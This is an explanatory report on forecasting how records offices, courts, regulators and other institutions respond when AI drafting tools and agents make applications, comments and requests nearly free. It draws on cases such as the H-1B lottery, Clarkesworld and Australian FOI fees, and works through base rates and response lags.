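# Forecasting how institutions respond when AI agents make applications, comments, petitions and requests nearly free

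## Why institutions relied on effort, and what AI agents change

Institutions that deal with the public receive a steady flow of submissions, such as job applications, comments on proposed rules, court claims and requests for government records. Most never needed a rule to keep the volume manageable, because each submission took its sender some time and skill. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a passable submission in seconds. AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that can use tools and carry out steps for a user with some autonomy, have begun to file submissions as well. When staff can't keep up, institutions tend to respond with filters, caps, fees or identity checks, or stop accepting submissions. Forecasting the response means estimating how long it will take, what form it will take, whom it will exclude by mistake and what senders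 will do next. The evidence comes mostly from earlier episodes in which some action suddenly took much less effort or money.

Panton, Vermont, has 660 residents. Its town clerk, Kyle Rowe, has handled budgets, vendor payments, tax disputes and requests for copies of town records. Vermont law does little to limit those requests. In *Municipal Data and Records*, a presentation to state legislators, Sheehan (2025) noted that anyone may ask, resident or not, that there is no limit on the volume of records, and that the job often falls to the clerk. The work seems to have stayed small because few people bothered to write. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), the data company SmartProcure used to write to Panton about once a year, then began writing once a quarter. Other companies then began sending more specific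 questions monthly or more often.

Small offices have almost no spare staff time. A commenter on Maine's records law told the Maine Legislature that in some towns one person serves as clerk, treasurer and code officer, and a single large request can stop ordinary business for days or weeks. Larger offices are strained too. By 22 June 2026, Chautauqua County in New York had received more than 600 requests under the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), double the number at the same point in 2025, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). One attorney was spending three to four days a week on them. The county attorney, Emily Woodard, blamed ChatGPT and asked for another paralegal, at a cost of $105,982.

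Woodard's explanation is a guess, and probably a partial one, because some of the growth is commercial. SmartProcure and a competitor, Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year across the United States. In the UK, *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports that Warren Seddon of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates records requests, told MPs he could not say definitively that AI had caused a massive rise in complaints to the office.

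In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit volume, and that the people on the receiving end can no longer keep up. Their first example is the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking new stories in 2023 because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and forwarded the result. The essay also covers newspapers' letters pages, academic journals, legislators' mail, courts and hiring. It gives examples but no counts, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

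### What a submission costs the sender

The cost of an action is the money, time and skill it takes to submit something, and the unpleasantness of doing so. In 2015, the public administration scholars Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divided such costs into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each type to things AI agents can do.

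Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how the rules work. A chatbot removes much of this effort when it mentions the service. In an ICO poll that Miller describes, around 12% of people said they had made a records request because a generative AI suggested it while they were researching something. If the poll sampled the general public, that would be several million Britons, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have counted any question to a public body as a records request. Still, the mechanism is real, and making requests easier to write would not have reached people who did not know they could ask.

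Compliance costs are the practical work of dealing with legal wording, forms, supporting documents, confusing websites and deadlines. Hannah and Paul George spent hundreds of hours opposing a plan to convert a building near their home in Kent, England. They then built Objector, an AI tool that checks a planning application against policy and writes a formal objection in minutes, according to a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

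Psychological costs are the strain of dealing with a bureaucracy, for example when people explain the same case to a fourth official, receive a rejection, or call again to ask what happened. An agent can keep the whole history of a case and follow up with officials, so the user hears from it only when there is something to decide.

### What consumer agents can do in December 2026

Until recently, AI made only the drafting easier. In 87% of the 84 surges in submissions to government that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people had a language model write the text and then completed the rest of the procedure by hand. Two products from the autumn of 2026 can also do some of those remaining steps.

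On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots, its assistants that take on standing tasks, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Until then a personal account had generally needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots keep working after the user closes the app. They can sign in to websites through a password manager, and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). Meta's Muse, which launched in September for adults in the United States, can call customer service for its user (ABC News 2026, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*). It also fills in forms and schedules appointments (Free Press Journal, *Meta Launches Muse AI*).

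OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an AI agent, called a Dot, that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user doesn't have to notice the price, know the policy or write to the shop. The steps would be much the same for a request to a benefits or records office. This is a company's description of its own product, and awkward logins on government portals may still stop an agent in practice, though access to a password manager removes one obstacle. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on AI as an intermediary between citizens and the state, reports that 21% of Australians in a 2025 survey said they had used generative AI to find information about government services.

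### Why a fall in cost releases hidden demand

A simple economic model links these costs to the number of submissions. A person submits when the expected benefit, which is the value of success multiplied by the chance of it, exceeds the cost. Someone with an even chance of getting a document worth $60 to them has an expected benefit of $30. They will write the request if it costs them $20 in time and trouble, but not if it costs $50.

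In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people each have a question that the records office could answer. The expected benefit is above $100 for 20 of them, between $30 and $100 for 80, between $5 and $30 for 300, and below $5 for the remaining 600. Each request takes the office two hours, and the office has 300 hours a year for requests.

| Cost of making a request | People who submit | Staff hours needed |
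|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 40 |
| $30 | 100 | 200 |
| $5 | 400 | 800 |

The first drop, of $70, adds 80 requests, which the office can handle. The second drop is only $25 but adds 300 requests, leaving the office with more than twice the work it can do. The new requests come from people who already had questions but did not think them worth the bother of asking. Even if a year passes quietly after writing becomes cheap, forecasters can infer little about what the next, smaller drop in cost will do.

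People do not calculate like this, and stigma or reluctance keeps many from claiming things that are clearly worth the effort. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this but think the model often describes whole populations well. They cite an app for requesting municipal services in Boston that led to a 33% increase in reports. They also note that AI may raise the expected benefit by making a submission more persuasive or complete. Sometimes reducing the effort is enough by itself to increase submissions. For example, people now contest benefit denials more often in German social courts, without any evidence that they win more often. The model fails where a rule already caps the number of submissions, as with one tax return per person per year.

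### More submissions, or longer ones

A surge is a rise in the number of submissions, or in their length and complexity, that strains the institution receiving them. The two kinds of surge need different remedies.

In 2026, when a Sydney go-kart track faced losing its lease, its operators appealed on social media, and supporters sent the city council 3,682 submissions with the help of AI. The previous record for a development application was 800, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The operators boasted that the submissions ran to 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. At about 94 words each, reading them all would take some 23 hours at an ordinary speed, so the 45 days can only be right if staff must also log, sort and answer every submission, at roughly six minutes apiece. When submissions are short, most of the work is in handling them rather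 than reading them.

Individual submissions can also be very long. Schmitz and colleagues found that some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. At 300 words a page, one such letter holds over three times as many words as all the Sydney submissions together. In the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UK records officers describe a milder version of this problem. AI-drafted requests can be very long and repetitive, ask for more, and make it harder to see what the person wants. Follow-up emails also grow when requesters let AI read and answer the office's replies.

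A rate limit caps how many submissions a person or account can make in a given period, but not how long each one takes to handle. In the invented town, 100 requests that take eight hours each fill 800 hours, the same as 400 two-hour requests, and a limit of two per person per year would stop none of them if no one sent more than two. A rate limit greatly reduces the number of requests only if a few people send many of them. Suppose ten people had sent 300 of the 400 requests. The limit would cut their 300 to 20, and the remaining 120 would take 240 hours, which the office can manage. If 400 different people had sent one each, the limit would change nothing. Panton's problem is closer to this second case, because a company that sends 180,000 requests a year around the country may send any one town only four.

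### Four kinds of submission and six restrictions

The forecasts cover four kinds of submission, which differ mainly in what the recipient owes the sender. Organizations that take applications for jobs, grants and publication plan to reject most applicants and can often do so quickly. Officials must consider public comments on proposed rules and plans, though US federal agencies need not verify who wrote them. Petitions and court filings can start a legal process. Records requests and complaints usually come with statutory deadlines, such as the 20 days in Chautauqua County.

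A restriction is any measure that limits or screens submissions. The table lists the six main forms, and its last column is a judgement about how each works by design.

| Restriction | Example | Source of the example | Does it reach longer submissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated filter | Captchas, the puzzles meant to stop bots, on records portals | Newsroom America | Only if it tests for length or content |
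| Rate limit | Caps per claimant during earlier surges | Schmitz and colleagues | No |
| Fee | An Indiana law that lets agencies charge requesters from other states | Newsroom America | Only if it rises with the work |
| Identity check | A bill, which the US House passed in 2024, to confirm that a real person sent each electronic comment | O'Reilly | No |
| Higher threshold | Narrower eligibility for a benefit | Schmitz and colleagues | In part |
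| Closed channel | *Clarkesworld* in 2023 | Schneier and Sanders | Yes, along with everything else |

Some institutions already have a rule about length. UK law lets an authority refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, and the ICO advises offices to help the person narrow it before refusing. An institution can also raise its capacity, the amount of submitted material it can examine properly in a given period, without trying to reduce demand. Chautauqua County did this when it hired its paralegal. The UK government has built Consult, a tool that sorts consultation responses by theme.

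### Wider access and heavier strain

People disagree about whether to welcome these changes. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rich have always been able to hire someone to write their letters, and that well-funded researchers could pay for help with their English. They think it is good that AI gives nearly everyone that help. The Georges' case strongly supports this view, since the couple had concluded that the planning system was impenetrable without expensive legal advice.

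The planners who receive these letters are legally obliged to read every one, and councils are bracing for thousands of complex comments per consultation, according to O'Reilly. Some of the new comments are also fake. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, and its board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. The AI-powered advocacy platform CiviClick had generated the emails. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, residents said they did not know anyone was using their names.

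The right response therefore depends largely on how many of the extra submissions come from real people with something to ask. Institutions need verification to handle a CiviClick campaign, but they need more readers to handle a thousand people like George. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for the second approach, objects that fees and caps don't distinguish between a bot campaign and a constituent who can finally put a request into words. Some of the strain also predates AI. *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, by Michele Kimball for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributes the record federal backlog to agencies' own inability to manage requests.

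In the invented town, a $25 fee on top of the $5 worth of effort would bring the count back to 100 and the workload back within the office's hours, but it would turn away 300 people who all had genuine questions. Some economists defend such hurdles, arguing that they screen out those who need a service least, but a fee also screens out those with the least money.

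## Wording the question and choosing past cases to compare

To forecast whether a real records office will adopt a fee like that, people need a question that a stranger could settle on a known date and a set of past cases that shows how often similar offices under similar pressure adopted such a fee. Carelessness with either can shift the final probability by tens of percentage points.

### From "clamp down" to a question someone can settle

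In September 2025 the Australian government proposed an application fee for freedom of information (FOI) requests, and ministers said AI bots were part of the reason. Someone reading the news that week might have asked, "Will Australia clamp down on AI-written records requests?"

Fifteen months later the question still has no agreed answer. According to the Parliament of Australia's page on the *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, the government introduced the bill on 3 September 2025, the House of Representatives passed it on 6 November, and the government took it off the Senate's agenda on 5 March 2026. Senator Gallagher told the chamber that the bill lacked the votes but that the government remained committed to the reform (transcript on OpenAustralia, 2026). A forecaster could claim a yes because the government tried and one chamber agreed, or a no because nobody ever paid the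 fee.

Researchers can also confuse proposed responses with adopted ones. Schmitz and colleagues write that Australia considered bringing back the fee for freedom of information (FOI) requests. Elsewhere they list "re-introducing FOI fees" among responses that appear effective, although a fee that never took effect can't have reduced requests.

Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, recommends in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* a check that it credits to the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. The writer imagines handing the question to a clairvoyant and considers whether the clairvoyant could say definitively what happened. A question about whether an institution will "clamp down" fails this check, but four changes fix it.

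1. Name an institution that can act. An Australian agency can't invent a fee, and it can't demand a name either, because the current Act lets people apply without identifying themselves. The change has to come through federal law.
2. Name a binding measure. "Clamp down" becomes "require a fee at the time of application". Announcements, advice to agencies and bills that only one chamber has passed don't count. "AI-written" goes too, since the fee would apply to every request and nobody would have to work out who or what wrote it.
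3. Give a date. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates, so "on 31 December 2027" is better than "in the next two years".
4. Name the source that decides. The Federal Register of Legislation, the official site for Australian law, would show the fee in the Act or its regulations. If the site is down, the FOI regulator's published guidelines can settle the matter.

The rewritten question is "On 31 December 2027, will Australian federal law require people to pay a fee when they apply for documents under the Freedom of Information Act 1982?" The writer should decide the borderline cases in advance. A fee for only some requesters counts as yes. A fee that Parliament has passed but that hasn't taken effect counts as no, and so do the charges for search time that agencies could already impose. The question leaves out the 2025 bill because another bill or a regulation could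 bring in the same fee.

The answer depends on which event and date the question names. In August 2025, a forecaster could have asked whether the government would introduce a bill with an application fee that year, whether the House would pass one, or whether such a fee would be in force on 31 March 2026. The first two answers would have been yes and the third no.

A precisely worded question can still fail to measure what the forecaster wants to know. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the contract paid out as a no. A question about whether an office has added a captcha would have the same problem if it relied on a press release, because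 offices seldom announce such changes. A dated copy of the submission page is a better source.

Sometimes the source named in a question lacks the data needed to resolve it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and asked an expert to check 100 of them. The expert annulled three because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the named sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. About 8% of Metaculus's human-written questions are annulled, according to the same paper. Looking up last year's figure in the source before publishing a question would catch many of these problems.

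A clampdown could take the form of a fee, an identity check, a rate limit or a closed channel. Metaculus suggests splitting a vague question into several testable ones, so a forecaster might write one for each. A single question about "any restriction" would be much more likely to resolve yes, since one office adding a captcha to one form would be enough. *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the common ways a question fails to capture the uncertainty that matters.

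Bosse and colleagues also found that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in yes, close to the 29% for their own questions. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a proposed change should therefore start nearer 30% than 50%. This starting point is crude because it depends on which questions people choose to ask, and past cases of the same kind should give a better one.

### Which past cases to admit

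A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. If 12 of 40 comparable offices adopted a fee, the base rate is 30%, which the forecaster then adjusts for anything unusual about the office in question.

Each past case should have a datable point when submitting became easier. Requests to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in 2023–24. eSafety attributed many of them to a campaign to tie up its staff, and most came through a website set up after a court case involving the agency. The website's launch can serve as the date for this case. Some of the volume curves that Schmitz and colleagues plot are harder to use because they begin to rise before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Forecasters should leave those cases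 out unless they can identify and date an earlier cause.

The action must also be countable in the same way before and after submitting became easier. Requests received and claims filed qualify, but a manager's statement that staff feel overwhelmed doesn't. If submissions have become longer but not more numerous, forecasters can count pages or staff hours instead.

Finally, there must be a gatekeeper with both the legal power and the practical means to restrict submissions. The town clerk in Panton, for example, has no power to cap requests, so counting the clerk as a gatekeeper who chose not to act would make the base rate too low. The state legislature is the right gatekeeper for that case, and legislatures take longer to act. Agencies that share a gatekeeper count as one case for any measure that only the gatekeeper can adopt. A federal fee in Australia would have covered every agency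 at once, so counting each agency as a separate yes would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

A question may fit several reference classes. Australia's proposed FOI fee could be compared with past responses by records offices under strain, or with past government bills that lacked a majority in the upper house. Rintoul, in *Labor's blame of 'AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs' for FOI attack*, reported during the Senate inquiry that the opposition Coalition, the Greens and key independent senators all opposed the bill, so by then the second class was clearly the better guide. When two sensible classes give very different base rates and nothing favours either, the forecast should probably fall between them.

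### The Schmitz dataset

The dataset Schmitz and colleagues published in August 2026 is the obvious place to look for AI-related cases. They searched the same 13 domains in each of 12 countries, including Estonia, Brazil, Japan and the United States. Ten of the domains were public services such as health, housing and tax. The other three were public participation, complaints to regulators, and access to information.

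For each pairing of country and domain, a language model with web search proposed services that might be experiencing a surge, 2,288 in all. One researcher discarded 78 by hand. A model then searched the web and filled in a standard record for each remaining service, and a second model criticised the record, for up to five rounds. The same researcher made the final decisions and kept 84 cases from 11 of the 12 countries.

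A service had to pass three tests. First, there had to be a plausible, specific way for AI to make submissions cheaper. Second, there had to be evidence, from an official statement or action or another strong source, that demand had changed in a way that fitted this mechanism. A rising count was not enough by itself. Third, a government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, had to have blamed AI for the change. The third test eliminated the most candidates.

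The 84 cases are 3.7% of the 2,288 candidates, but that figure doesn't measure how often services experience surges. The candidates aren't a random sample, because the model was instructed to look for services that might be in trouble. A service with a large surge could also fail to qualify as a case because nobody had mentioned AI in public. Schmitz and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages and acknowledge that no second person coded the cases independently.

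Submissions rose in number in 50 of the cases, became longer or more complex in 76, and did both in 42. Generated text drove 87% of the cases, and the researchers saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. That could mean that text generation is easier to use than agents. But officials can also spot a strangely worded letter, while a short form looks much the same whoever fills it in. The lack of observed cases is therefore weak evidence that agents weren't filing forms, and it doesn't cover Dots and Muse, which launched after the paper appeared.

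Only 25 of the cases have a series of yearly volumes, so under the rule about countable actions, at most 25 could enter a reference class for rising numbers without more research. The other cases can still show how offices describe their problems and what they tried.

### Whether AI caused the surge

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The paper uses ten cases as illustrations, including Australian FOI requests, for which the evidence is mixed.

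On 2 September 2025 a senior minister, Mark Butler, told reporters, "Many of them we're sure are AI-bot generated requests." When a Senate committee asked for proof, Rintoul reports, Brooke Hartigan of Home Affairs replied that the department's system does not collect that information. The Australian Federal Police told The Nightly that it had not detected any AI-generated requests. *Chapter 2* of the committee's report on the bill notes that agencies have no statutory duty to record whether requests are AI-generated. Ministers also cited the surge in requests at eSafety, but Startup Daily found that those requests came through an online FOI tool, not from AI bots.

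However, according to a briefing that the Attorney-General's Department released under FOI, one agency had found AI-generated content in almost 20% of the personal FOI matters it had on hand and in 50% of its other FOI matters. The apparent conflict mostly disappears once we separate people drafting requests with a chatbot, which seems to be common, from bots filing requests on their own, for which nobody produced evidence. Senator David Shoebridge put this distinction to officials at a later hearing, according to The Nightly's *Attorney-General's department unable to produce evidence to 'AI bots' claims*.

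The attribution test may skew base rates by favouring surges that led to a restriction or an attempt at one. A government that wants to charge a fee has a reason to blame AI in public, and that statement helps the surge qualify for the dataset. An office that quietly hires another clerk has much less reason to explain itself to reporters.

Researchers can sometimes check the submissions themselves for signs of AI use. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal civil cases in the United States without a lawyer, flags probable AI writing from the text of their complaints. It compares 7,284 cases from before AI tools with 5,167 from after. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged ones had a median citation density of 6.01, against 3.98 before AI and 4.40 for unflagged complaints from the same period. On standard forms, flagged complaints had a lower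 median than unflagged ones, at 4.44 against 5.79. Citations alone are therefore a poor sign of AI use where a form limits what people write. Even a perfect detector would show only that people had used AI, not that AI led them to sue, since some of them would have sued anyway.

### Surges that nobody reported

People remember surges that ended in a fee or a closed inbox because those made the news. They rarely remember cases where submitting became cheaper or easier and nothing changed, or where an office absorbed a surge by hiring staff or letting the queue grow. Schmitz and colleagues say they collected only positive instances.

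To find the missing cases, a forecaster should start with the change that made submissions easier and list every institution it affected before checking what any of them did. For the Australian FOI website, the list would include every federal agency it could reach, not only eSafety. Annual statistics then show which agencies saw a rise. Budget papers often show surges that institutions absorbed, in the form of requests for staff, like the paralegal in Chautauqua County. Parliamentary websites list bills that failed. The 2,204 candidates that Schmitz and colleagues rejected are also worth rechecking, since some may have had surges that nobody blamed on AI.

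In an invented example, forty agencies accept requests by email, and a free website makes it easier to write to all of them. Ten agencies see a surge. Six of the ten adopt a restriction within two years, and the other four cope without one. A news search finds all six restrictions but only one of the other four cases, so a forecaster relying on it would put the restriction rate after a surge at six in seven instead of six in ten.

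| Cases counted | Restrictions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surges in the news | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| All surges | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| All agencies the website affected | 6 of 40 | 15% |

The 60% applies to an office that already has a surge of submissions, the 15% applies to one that has only just become easier to reach, and the 86% is wrong for both.

A forecaster can estimate the effect of missing cases even when nobody can find them. In the example, the search found every restricted surge but only a quarter of the unrestricted ones, so a restricted surge was four times as likely to turn up. The observed odds of restriction were 6 to 1. Dividing by four gives 1.5 to 1, which matches the true rate of 60%.

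The same correction works on the real dataset. Governments had added friction, such as access limits, in 14 of the 84 cases, so the observed odds are 14 to 70. Nobody knows the right reporting ratio, but trying different values shows how it affects the answer.

| Chance that a restricted surge enters the dataset, relative to an unrestricted one | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 29% |
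| Equally likely | 17% |
| Twice as likely | 9% |
| Four times as likely | 5% |

The first row is possible, because an office that adds a captcha without announcing it may escape notice. For fees and closed channels, which tend to make the news, twice as likely is a reasonable guess, and it gives 9%. The count of 14 may also be one too high if it includes Australia's abandoned fee. But 9% understates how many of these surges will eventually lead to a restriction, because many were still recent when the researchers looked, and a government that had done nothing by mid-2026 could still act later. Statisticians call these censored cases, and counting them as a final no would bias the base rate downwards.

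## Estimating how long the response takes

A question with a fixed closing date needs an estimate of how quickly the institution will respond as well as a base rate, because a censored case may still end in a restriction. The first lag, from the fall in cost to the surge, depends on how fast the work grows and how much spare capacity the institution has. The second lag, from the surge to the first binding restriction, depends more on who has the power to act.

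### Dating the three events

The fall in cost should be dated to the day people could first use the cheaper method. On 31 January 2019, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule that let employers enter the lottery for H-1B visas, which go to skilled foreign workers, with a short online form instead of a full petition. The rule took effect that April, but DHS suspended the form for a year to test it, and employers first used it in the spring of 2020. Dating the fall in cost to 2019 would therefore overstate the first lag by a year.

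The surge begins in the first counting period when the work exceeds what the institution can examine properly. If nobody knows that limit, the first clear break from earlier counts can mark the start. The first official complaint is a poor substitute because institutions often complain when they are about to act, which makes the second lag look shorter than it was.

A restriction counts from the day it takes effect. Schmitz and colleagues studied 84 cases and found that governments had responded explicitly in 56% of them, but usually with something narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. Counting guidance as a restriction would make the lags look much shorter.

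### How long spare capacity lasts

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about reviewers who can't keep up with AI-assisted submissions, derives a formula that can estimate the first lag. Load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each takes to review. Slack, written s, is capacity divided by load at the start. If load grows by a fraction g each year, it is (1+g)^t times its original size after t years, and it overtakes a fixed capacity when (1+g)^t passes s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

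t = ln(s) / ln(1+g)

When a request cost $30, the invented town's records office had 300 hours available and 200 hours of work, so its slack was 1.5. Suppose the work then grows by 33% a year. The number of mathematics papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, grew at about that rate between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The work will fill the office's available hours in 0.405 / 0.285 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months. Longer submissions also raise g. If requests rise by 20% a year and the time to handle each one rises by 11% a year, load grows by a factor of 1.20 × 1.11 = 1.33 a year.

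Naito argues that extra capacity adds little time, because the formula uses only the logarithm of slack, whereas the growth rate is in the denominator. The town's figures only partly support this.

| Change made at the start | Years until overload |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Capacity rises each year by 10% of its original level | 2.1 |
| Growth falls by half, to 16.5% | 2.7 |
| Capacity doubles | 3.9 |
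| Growth falls to 11% | 3.9 |
| Growth falls to 4% | 10.3 |
| Growth stops | Never |

Doubling the staff adds 2.4 years, while halving growth adds only 1.2. In the town's case, slowing growth adds more time than doubling the staff only if it brings the growth rate below about 11%. For an office that starts with slack above about 2.2, halving a 33% growth rate adds more time than doubling capacity. Naito's argument is much stronger over a longer period, because the town would need 11.5 times its present capacity to last ten years at 33% growth.

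The 11% row would also apply if the town limited the number of requests but the time needed to handle each one kept growing by 11% a year. The limit would give the town as much time as doubling its staff would, but the office would still end up overloaded.

The formula assumes that growth compounds, so it doesn't fit a one-off rise. Reports to the city of Boston rose by 33% after it introduced an app, but an office with a slack of 1.5 could absorb a single rise of that size indefinitely. Naito makes the same point about a finding that researchers who adopted language models posted 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, which were one-time increases, not annual rates. The formula also fits sudden jumps poorly. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. A jump of that size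 would use up a slack of 1.5 within the month.

Nobody has measured slack or growth well enough to test the formula on real institutions, and Naito describes the formula's central constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. In a simulation with assumed ranges, an institution that only added reviewers became overloaded in year five in the median run. When submissions grew by 50% to 100% a year, the median was two years or less. These results suggest that first lags of one to five years are plausible for steady growth, and that a doubling of submissions each year leaves almost no time.

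### The H-1B lottery, 2020 to 2026

The H-1B lottery has unusually good data on both lags. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs the programme, holds a draw when employers ask for more. Until 2020 employers had to prepare a complete petition to enter, but now they register online first. DHS's *Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File H-1B Petitions* (2019) estimated that petitions that lost the draw cost employers $53.5 million to $85.6 million a year, and that registering those workers online would cost $6.2 million to $10.1 million, about 88% less. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS publishes final rule requiring $10 fee per registration* records that DHS added a $10 fee before the first draw under the new system, compared with $460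 to file a petition.

Companies, a business association and the US government's advocate for small businesses had warned that such an easy form would bring a flood of entries. DHS replied that it did not expect a significant increase in petitions overall. It barred an employer from registering the same person twice and required employers to attest that they meant to file a petition. Different employers could still register the same person, and each registration counted as a separate entry in the draw.

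USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) gives the number of eligible registrations for each year. The agency labels them by the fiscal year in which the job would start, so registrations from spring 2020 appear under 2021. The table instead uses the year employers registered.

| Spring | Eligible registrations | For people with one registration | For people with several |
|---|---|---|---|
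| 2020 | 269,424 | 241,299 | 28,125 |
| 2021 | 301,447 | 211,304 | 90,143 |
| 2022 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 |
| 2023 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 |
| 2024 | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 |
| 2025 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 |

Registrations for people registered by several employers more than tripled in the second year, while the total rose by only 12%. By 2023 they made up 54% of the total. Some people have several genuine job offers, as DHS (2023) acknowledged when it proposed a new rule. But the largest number of registrations for one person rose from 18 in 2020 to 41 and then 83, and at $10 each, 83 registrations cost $830. In 2022, the 13 companies in one group each registered more than 500 people. Other companies in the group had also registered nearly all of those people. USCIS selected at least 175 registrations from each company, but none of the companies then filed more than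 11 petitions.

Multiple registrations reduced the chances of people who had only one. In the first round of the 2020 draw, USCIS selected 45% of people with a single registration. In 2022 it selected 26% of people with one registration and 97% of people with ten or more.

DHS first tried to enforce the existing rules. Before the 2022 season it made employers certify that they had not worked with others to improve a person's chances, and it opened investigations. Registrations for people with several employers still rose by 83% that year and by another 148% the next. In October 2023, citing the time needed to pursue individual offenders, DHS proposed drawing people instead of registrations, so that a person with 83 entries would have the same chance as a person with one.

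DHS then went from proposal to a rule in force in 19 weeks. It published the proposal on 23 October 2023 as part of a much larger package, took comments for 60 days and received 1,315. It then separated the lottery provisions from the rest so that they would be ready for the next draw. The final rule, *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), appeared on 2 February and took effect on 4 March.

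Eligible registrations fell by 38% that spring, and those for people with several employers fell by 88%. The fee was still $10, so it can't explain the fall. USCIS put the average at 1.06 registrations per person, down from 1.70, which implies about 446,000 people in 2023 and 442,000 in 2024. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from fewer repeat entries. USCIS attributes part of the fall to investigations, which may have deterred some employers.

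Later years are harder to interpret. The fee rose to $215 for the 2025 draw, and registrations for people with a single employer fell 21%. The 2026 draw was the first to give better odds to higher-paid workers, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* (2026). By then some hires also required a $100,000 fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026).

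If the surge began in March 2021, when multiple registrations tripled, the first lag was one year and the second was 35 months. A forecaster who watched only total registrations would date the surge to March 2022 and get a second lag of about two years. One who waited for USCIS to describe the rise publicly, as it did in *FY 2024 H-1B Initial Registration Period Updates* (2023), would get a second lag of less than a year. The 2022 certification could also count as the first restriction, but it relied on the honesty of the employers it targeted and did not visibly slow them.

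### Eleven episodes

The next table compares the H-1B case with ten others. The dates for email, robocalls, White House petitions, Regulations.gov and the magazine *Clarkesworld* are the commonly published dates of well-known launches, rules and announcements. They are accurate enough to measure lags in years, but measuring lags in weeks would require checking the original notices.

| Episode | Cheaper method available | Surge | First binding restriction | Second lag |
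|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Mid-1990s | About 1996 | 1997, shared blocklists | About a year |
| Robocalls in the US | Mid-2000s | By October 2012 | November 2017, carriers may block some calls | 5 years |
| White House petitions | 22 September 2011 | September 2011 | October 2011, higher threshold | Under a month |
| Regulations.gov comments | January 2003 | No clear date | No clear date | Unknown |
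| H-1B registrations | March 2020 | March 2021 | 4 March 2024, one chance per person | 35 months |
| *Clarkesworld* | 30 November 2022 | Early 2023 | 20 February 2023, closure | Under 2 months |
| Records requests in Washington State | No clear date | By the end of 2015 | 23 July 2017, right to refuse bots | 19 months |
| arXiv review and position papers in computer science | 30 November 2022 | By 2025 | 2025, peer review required first | Perhaps under a year |
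| Australian FOI requests | 2023–24 | Year to June 2024 | None by December 2026 | Over 29 months |
| Japanese patent applications | 30 November 2022 | December 2025 | None reported by August 2026 | Over 8 months |
| German social court claims | 30 November 2022 | 2025 | None reported by August 2026 | Over 7 months |

The first date in the Australian row comes from the website that carried most of eSafety's extra requests. For the other four AI cases, the table dates the fall in cost to ChatGPT's release, which is clearly too early for some of them. *Clarkesworld* had a surge within weeks, while Japan's patent office had one after three years. Early chatbots could write fluent text, which is all a short story needs, but they handled the technical and legal detail of patent applications badly, so the cost of those probably fell later. A forecaster should date the fall in cost from the first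 tool that could do the particular job.

Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. At that rate, a slack of 1.5 lasts about 11 months.

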